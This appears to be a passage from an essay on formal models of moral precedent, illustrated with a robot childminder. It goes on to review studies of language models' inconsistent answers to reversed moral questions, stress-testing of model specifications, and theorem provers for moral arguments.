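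Canavotto suggests counting each decision's supporters and defeaters. One decision is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. Here each option has one of each, so they tie. Suppose the mother also lets Leo go out in the dark, because of a promise, on an evening when a friend is waiting. Letting the next child go then has two supporters and one defeater, while refusing has one supporter and two defeaters, so the robot should let the child go. I find this hard to accept as a way to resolve a moral disagreement, because the parent who is at home on more evenings will usually win. Canavotto offers the count only as a reasonable guide, and she leaves open what to do when different reasons for the same outcome get different counts.

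A second approach is to consider who made each decision and when. In *When Precedents Clash* (2024), Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo add the hierarchy of courts and the dates of cases to a formal model of precedent. A robot's makers could similarly rank parents above babysitters, since a babysitter's decisions should not bind the parents. Rank does not settle disagreements between equals, though, and if the latest decision always won, the mother could reverse the father's decision by making her own a week later.

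A third approach is to take a majority vote among the precedents that apply to the new case. *A Bayesian View of the Result Model* describes a majority model alongside a strict model and a probabilistic one.

The fourth approach treats precedents as evidence of differing quality. Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (2025), describe a program that learns from data how reliable each precedent is, combines those that apply, and gives a decision with a confidence score. The simplest version of this calculation multiplies odds. Suppose one precedent with a reliability of 90% favours letting the child go, and two with a reliability of 70% favour refusing. Starting from even odds, the odds of "go" are

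9 × (3/7)² ≈ 1.65

or about 62%. The program would let the child go, although a majority vote would refuse.

Morello and colleagues compared their program with other extensions of the result model and a strong machine-learning system on a set of legal cases called DIAS. Such a test measures how well a program predicts court decisions, which is a sensible goal for a lawyer advising a client. For a childminder, though, a precedent would count as "reliable" if it agreed with the family's other decisions, even if the family were consistently too strict. Multiplying the odds also treats the precedents as independent, so two decisions that the same tired parent made on the same evening would count as two pieces of evidence.

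I think Canavotto's rule is the better basis for a robot that can phone someone, because it shows which questions earlier decisions settle. The program that combines evidence is more useful when nobody can answer the phone. A robot could use both, following the program's confidence score only where the rule allows either outcome.

### Distinguishing and overruling

One objection to precedent is that a wrong decision binds as firmly as a right one. The order of decisions also matters. If the mother had decided Zoe's case before the father decided Leo's, the original constraint would have forbidden him to refuse Leo because of the dark. Rawls's method, by contrast, gives a judgement no special standing for having been made first.

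Part of the reply is that precedents bind less strictly than rules. Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) argues that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. They may still distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference in the new case, as the father did in the childminder example. If the mother's first decision had created the rule "if a parent has promised, let the child go", he would have broken it by refusing Leo. But she had weighed a promise only against a cold, and he also had to consider darkness.

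To distinguish Mia's case, the father needed either a new factor that favoured his side or the absence of part of the mother's reason. He could not have pointed out that Leo had a friend waiting, since that favours letting him go, or relied on the absence of a factor that the mother had not included in her reason. Distinguishing is therefore more restricted than GenEth's option of adding a feature, as long as nobody can add factors at will.

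Courts also reinterpret precedents, deciding that the earlier judge's real reason was not quite the one stated. Similarly, the father might later explain that he meant "dark, and Leo's bike has no lights". The model can't naturally represent this correction, because the stated reason fixes the ranking. The robot would have to replace the stored case with a narrower one, then check whether any decisions made in the meantime relied on the old version.

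Overruling goes further. A court with enough authority declares an earlier decision wrong, and that decision is no longer binding. In the model, this amounts to deleting a case. In the family's dispute about promises and darkness, deleting either Leo's or Zoe's case makes the set consistent again. The parents have to choose which, because deleting Leo's would require the robot to let the next child with a promise go out in the dark, while deleting Zoe's would require it to refuse.

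Horty defends precedent on different grounds, arguing that it helps a society coordinate. When many judges decide separately, respect for earlier decisions lets people predict what the next judge will do. This argument is strong in law and fairly good for household rules about bedtimes and bicycles, where children resent a sibling getting a different answer. It is weaker for serious moral questions, because if the first decision about a frightened child was cruel, there is little benefit in being able to predict that later ones will be cruel too.

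### How much two decisions settle

A precedent system decides only what its cases require, so it can leave many situations undecided. The four factors in the example combine into nine situations with at least one factor on each side, and the first two decisions settle eight of them. The robot must refuse whenever it is dark, and it must let the child go if it promised to and a cold is the only factor against going. The one situation still undecided has only the friend on one side and only the cold on the other.

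That success is misleading, because it depends on the small number of factors. With one more factor on each side (good bike lights and a busy road, say), there are 49 such situations, and the same two decisions settle 16 of them. With ten factors on each side, there are 1,046,529, and the two decisions settle 2,048, or about 0.2%. More decisions would help, and real requests would cluster in a few familiar situations, but a family would still have to answer a lot of phone calls in the first few months.

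The Andersons' learner would answer most of the open questions by default. Asking a parent is safer but assumes that one is available and doesn't mind the interruption.

Someone must first list the factors and decide which side each favours, because the model takes both as given. A waiting friend usually counts in favour of going, but not if the friend has been daring Mia to ride on the main road, so the particularists' worry about features that change direction applies here too. The basic model also treats "getting dark" as either present or absent, though dusk and midnight are very different. Later versions allow a factor to have several values, which can distinguish dusk from midnight, but someone must still put the values in order.

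Canavotto and Horty addressed part of this problem in two 2023 papers by letting precedents decide intermediate questions, such as whether a trip is dangerous. Suppose the father decides that a ride in fog is dangerous even if it is short, and the mother decides that a promised ride along a busy road is dangerous and that the danger outweighs the promise. The robot then has to refuse a short, promised ride in fog. If the parents had decided outcomes directly from the facts, neither would have compared fog with a promise, and the question would still be open. Intermediate questions therefore let each decision settle more cases, and they let parents work out what "dangerous" means case by case, although someone still has to decide that danger is one of the questions.

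Work on the theory continued in 2025 with Canavotto's longer study, *Reasoning with Inconsistent Precedents*, and a book on the logic of precedent (Horty 2025). The robot childminder remains a proposal. The nearest thing to a practical programme is AXAIS, a project led by Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis. According to WWTF, the Viennese research fund that supports it, the project aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, automatically into a form that AI systems can apply and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions. A traffic code already names many of the relevant factors, including darkness, speed and right of way, and usually makes clear which way they count, but parents who want a robot to mind their children have no such text to start from.

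## Language models under reversed questions and generated cases

The Andersons' swapped cases rely on the assumption that a judge who prefers one action won't favour the other when the question is reversed. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often break this assumption, so anyone using a model in place of the ethicist would have to ask it both versions of the question.

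A language model can also write the awkward cases that GenEth leaves the ethicist to think up. In both roles it works with ordinary prose instead of lists of scores, which makes it much harder to tell whether two cases are the same.

### "No" to both questions

In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version of the question asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. If those are the only options, answering "no" to both means deciding to stay in the first version and to leave in the second. If *d* is the set of duty differences for leaving compared with staying, the first answer makes −*d* a positive case and the second makes *d* a positive case. The two cases add up to zero on every duty,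 which is a contradiction, so no principle can fit both answers.

This works only for questions about what to do. A model can consistently answer "no" to both "Would it be wrong to leave?" and "Would it be wrong to stay?", because both choices might be acceptable.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people on questions of this kind. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Two more studies, with 474 and 491 people, tested the effect of rewording. The last study used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and newer models have since replaced all four.

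404 Media reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" for the Reddit dilemmas was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. Most of the models leaned towards "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as an exception in the second study.

An average gap can hide contradictions. Suppose a judge answers "no" to both wordings in a share *n* of the dilemmas and "yes" to both in a share *y*. Support for leaving is then higher under the second wording by *n* − *y*. A judge who says "no" twice in 20 of 100 dilemmas and "yes" twice in another 20 shows no gap despite 40 contradictions. A small gap among people is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, and counting the contradictory pairs directly would be better.

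The tendency to say "no" probably comes from fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text-predicting program into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that, in the fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 was strongly biased. The version without fine-tuning was not, and neither was Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence about Llama but weaker evidence about other companies' models.

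### When the default changes

Cheung and colleagues also found a bias towards doing nothing, which they call omission bias. One question was about a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people. On questions like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before.

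In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of this bias from 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and you are with a friend who knows how to put it down humanely.

| | The friend is waiting for your word | The friend will do it unless you intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | Will you stop your friend? |
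| Result of "no" | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |

Answering "no" to both versions of a question leads to opposite outcomes, and Lee and colleagues classify this as omission bias. They classify answering "yes" to both as action bias.

However, "no" to both is a contradiction only if it doesn't matter who set events in motion. Suppose there is a duty not to interfere, and each duty is scored from −1 to 1. The two "no" answers then give the positive cases (−2, 2) and (2, 2), where the first number is for ending suffering and the second is for not interfering. Their sum is (0, 4), so a principle can fit both, as "never interfere" does. That principle is consistent but poor, since it would rule out rescuing anyone. Someone who rejects it is objecting to the pair of answers on moral grounds, not logical ones.

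The test also gives the same score to a model biased toward answering "no" and one biased toward inaction, because "no" means doing nothing in all its pairs. Cheung and colleagues separated the two biases by rewording a question while keeping the physical action the same.

Lee and colleagues tested 13 models, including these five:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
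|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Grok 4.3's average gap of 2.8 points is misleading. The model changed its preferred outcome in more than a quarter of the dilemmas, but its "no" and "yes" pairs nearly cancel in the average.

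These figures come from unusually difficult dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 pairs from the standpoint of five moral theories, and kept those in which at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Across the eight models in their main test, about 30% of answers were "no" to both for the dilemmas kept, compared with 12% for those left out.

### Prompts that ask a model to check itself

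Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that might reduce the bias. The averages for the eight models were:

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Give a tentative answer, then argue against it | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
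| Give a tentative answer, then imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

The last prompt is the closest to a consistency check, and it made the models much less consistent. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model prompted for a tentative answer tends to favor inaction and then generate reasons for that answer. Step-by-step reasoning halved the "no" pairs but more than doubled the "yes" pairs, so counting both as errors removes nearly half of the improvement.

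Having the model state a principle was of limited help, because it received the two versions of a dilemma in separate requests and could state a different principle for each. GenEth, by contrast, applies one stored principle to every case. A program that sends both questions to the model and compares the answers is more reliable than a prompt that leaves the comparison to the model.

### What moved the answer?

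When a reversed question changes a model's answer, the cause may be trivial. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that a model's moral answers can shift when a researcher merely relabels "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the possible causes. Huang ran 1.35 million trials, putting 20 dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations. Nearly all the dilemmas came word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are much newer than those in the 2025 experiment.

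The two questions in each pair are identical except that one uses "approve" and the other "oppose" for the same course of action. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when "yes" means support, and *p*₋ the probability that it supports the action when "no" means support. The average of *p*₊ and *p*₋ estimates the model's view, and the difference *p*₊ − *p*₋ measures its bias toward answering "yes" or "no". A model that always answers "no" has *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1. Its average is 0.5 and its difference is −1, so its answers give no information about its view.

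Huang also reversed the order in which the prompt lists "yes" and "no". With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without step-by-step reasoning had a difference of −0.91, close to the worst possible. Of this, −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards whichever word came last. With "no" first, the position bias favours "yes", so the difference is −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. When the model reasoned before answering, the difference moved 0.70 closer to zero. Results like these come mostly from close dilemmas, because when a model strongly favours one side, its answers are consistent however the question is worded.

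GPT-5.6 Luna seemed to have the opposite problem. With reasoning turned off, its difference was only −0.08, small enough to be due to chance. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and varied which letter stood for which answer, Luna showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. But when Huang reversed the whole question in a follow-up experiment to ask about the other action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the bias fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Whether Luna appears biased therefore depends on whether the researcher changes the verb or the action.

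When the reversed question changes the verb, answering "no" to both versions may also express neutrality, because a person can neither approve nor oppose a course. Huang points out that when the models answered in their own words, 97.5% of their responses clearly chose a side. This is only partial evidence against neutrality, since at least one of his prompts began "You must decide", and a person can choose a course without approving of it.

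Answers in the models' own words were easy to interpret. Two other language models independently recorded which course each of 23,035 responses chose, and they agreed on 99.3%. They disagreed only about whether a response chose a course, never about which one. The recorded choices matched the answering models' separate ratings of each course fairly closely, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Researchers who want moral judgements from a language model should therefore let it answer freely and record the choice afterwards, though two free answers can still contradict each other.

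### Edge cases written for a user

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), a language model interviews the user in free conversation, for example by asking open questions or describing edge cases, and infers from the answers how the user wants it to behave. Li and colleagues applied the method to moral reasoning, recommending content and checking email addresses. Users reported that the interview took less effort than writing instructions or labelling examples, and that it raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

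Raising new considerations is valuable, but a user who enjoys the conversation may still give conflicting answers, and no step in the method guarantees that anyone will notice. Suppose a care worker tells the model that the robot should notify a nurse whenever Mrs Hall misses her heart pill. Ten minutes later, she says that the robot should stay quiet if Mrs Hall skips "her morning tablet" while her daughter is visiting. If the morning tablet is the heart pill, the second answer contradicts the first. The model might ask about this, or it might record an exception for family visits that the care worker never intended.

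A more systematic way to choose edge cases is to look for one on which two principles disagree even though both fit the known cases, such as the case of the driver slightly over the speed limit. A language model could turn that case's duty differences into a story about a man driving home on an empty road at 34 miles an hour where the limit is 30.

But the story has to match the numbers. If the model adds a child on the pavement to make the scene more vivid, the harm score changes and the verdict no longer settles the question about speeding. Somebody other than the model should score the finished story before the program uses the verdict.

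### Disagreement as a sign of a faulty text

The principles under test can also come from AI developers, who publish specifications, sometimes called constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. Two rules in a specification may conflict in a situation its writers never considered. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such situations by generating more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, collecting responses from twelve models, and measuring how much the responses differed.

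Suppose a specification has one rule to assume that users mean well and another to avoid helping anyone harm themselves. A user asks how many sleeping pills would be dangerous. One model gives the number, but another trained on the same specification declines. This difference suggests that the specification doesn't settle the case. Either the two rules contradict each other by requiring incompatible answers, or they leave a gap because neither clearly applies.

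Zhang and colleagues found that violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. Contradictory rules would produce this pattern, because a model that obeys one has to break the other.

The evidence is indirect, though. Models may disagree because one of them learned a clear rule badly, or because the case was close and their answers differed by chance, as the experiments with reversed questions suggest can happen. Models from different companies may also disagree because their developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues found systematic differences between model families in which values they prioritized, and such differences aren't evidence of a fault in any one company's text.

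Agreement is even harder to interpret. If all twelve models decline to answer because they learned the same cautious habits, the specification may still not cover the question, and the test would not detect that gap.

The 5- to 13-fold ratio also doesn't show what share of violations the test finds. Suppose the models disagree strongly in 5% of scenarios. If violations are 13 times as common there as elsewhere, those scenarios contain about 41% of all violations, and if they are five times as common, about 21%. The method is a good way to decide which scenarios people should read first, but a developer who read only those would miss most of the violations.

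A direct test would give the scenario and the specification to several readers and have them find the passages that support each response. If they find one passage that requires answering and another that forbids it, they have found a contradiction without relying on any model's behaviour. This matters because, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out, when principles conflict or leave something open, the annotators who rate responses and the training process determine which response is better, and the result may never be added to the specification.

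### A theorem prover for moral arguments

A theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, can find contradictions between written principles with certainty if someone first translates the prose into formulas. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, use a language model for the translation. In each of their 103 examples, the model translates some premises, a conclusion and an explanation that connects them. The system then checks that the premises and explanation don't contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction, and the prover tries to derive the conclusion. If the prover fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

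The best combination, GPT-4o with a logic called KD, produced a valid explanation for 80 of the 103 examples (77.67%). In KD, *O* means "ought", and an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. Its distinctive axiom is that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

In KD, answering "no" to both questions about the roommate leads to a contradiction. Let *L* stand for leaving the call, and read each "no" as "you ought not to". The first answer is *O*(not *L*). The second is *O*(not staying), which is *O*(*L*) because not staying is leaving. By the axiom, leaving is then permitted, so *O*(not *L*) is false, which contradicts the first answer.

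The prover can complete this proof only if the language model translates "stay in the meeting" as not leaving. If the model uses a new symbol *S* instead, the two answers become *O*(not *L*) and *O*(not *S*), and the prover finds no contradiction. The result also depends on the choice of logic, since philosophers who believe in tragic dilemmas, where every option is wrong, would reject the axiom.

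A valid explanation can still rest on a false premise. In one of Farjami and colleagues' examples, a patient who is severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The explanation is that the refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision, so the reason to treat him remains. The model could reach the same conclusion about a clear-headed patient by adding the premise that refusing life-saving treatment is always a sign of confusion. The proof would be valid, but the added premise would serve the same purpose as a feature invented to remove a contradiction in GenEth. The success rate measures whether conclusions follow from their explanations, so someone still has to judge whether the explanations are true.

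### When are two stories the same case?

GenEth finds a contradiction by comparing two lists of numbers. Two stories match exactly only if one is a copy of the other; otherwise they may differ in dozens of details, such as names, the time of day and who spoke first. A person or a program has to decide that none of these differences matters morally before calling the verdicts on two stories contradictory.

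In OMIT, GPT-5 rewrote each dilemma as a pair, under instructions to keep the people and the two outcomes the same and change only what happens by default. The instructions also ruled out, for example, making the person about to act the decision-maker's boss, because a model might then answer "no" out of deference.

Even so, the pairs can differ in ways that matter. In one example from the instructions, you owe money to a relative who is now rich while you are struggling. In the first version you have done nothing about repaying it, and in the second you have scheduled a bank transfer for the next morning. Someone might reasonably think cancelling a payment is worse than not starting one. The deer pair has a similar problem, because stopping the friend overrides the friend's own decision, while declining to give the word doesn't.

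One solution is to have a model extract the relevant features from each story and then compare the lists, as GenEth does. Small errors add up, though. Suppose there are five yes-or-no features and the model reads each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. Two descriptions of the same case would produce matching lists only about 61% of the time, so the program would miss 39% of the contradictions. It would also treat about 6% of the pairs that differ in exactly one feature as identical, and report contradictions that don't exist.

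Asking a model directly whether two stories are morally the same avoids the list of features, but a model that has already given opposite verdicts can always find some difference to justify them, as people can. It is safer to decide whether the stories match before anyone sees the verdicts. Huang's result with the transcribing models is only mildly encouraging here, because matching an answer to one of two known courses of action is much easier than comparing two unfamiliar stories.

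Writing a matching case is easier than finding one. Suppose a care worker says that the robot should notify the nurse about a resident who has refused her blood-pressure tablets. A language model could copy that story word for word and add that the resident has also felt dizzy all morning. If the care worker now says that the robot should not notify the nurse, the program has found an a fortiori conflict without comparing any other details. Somebody still has to confirm one thing, that dizziness is a reason to call the nurse.
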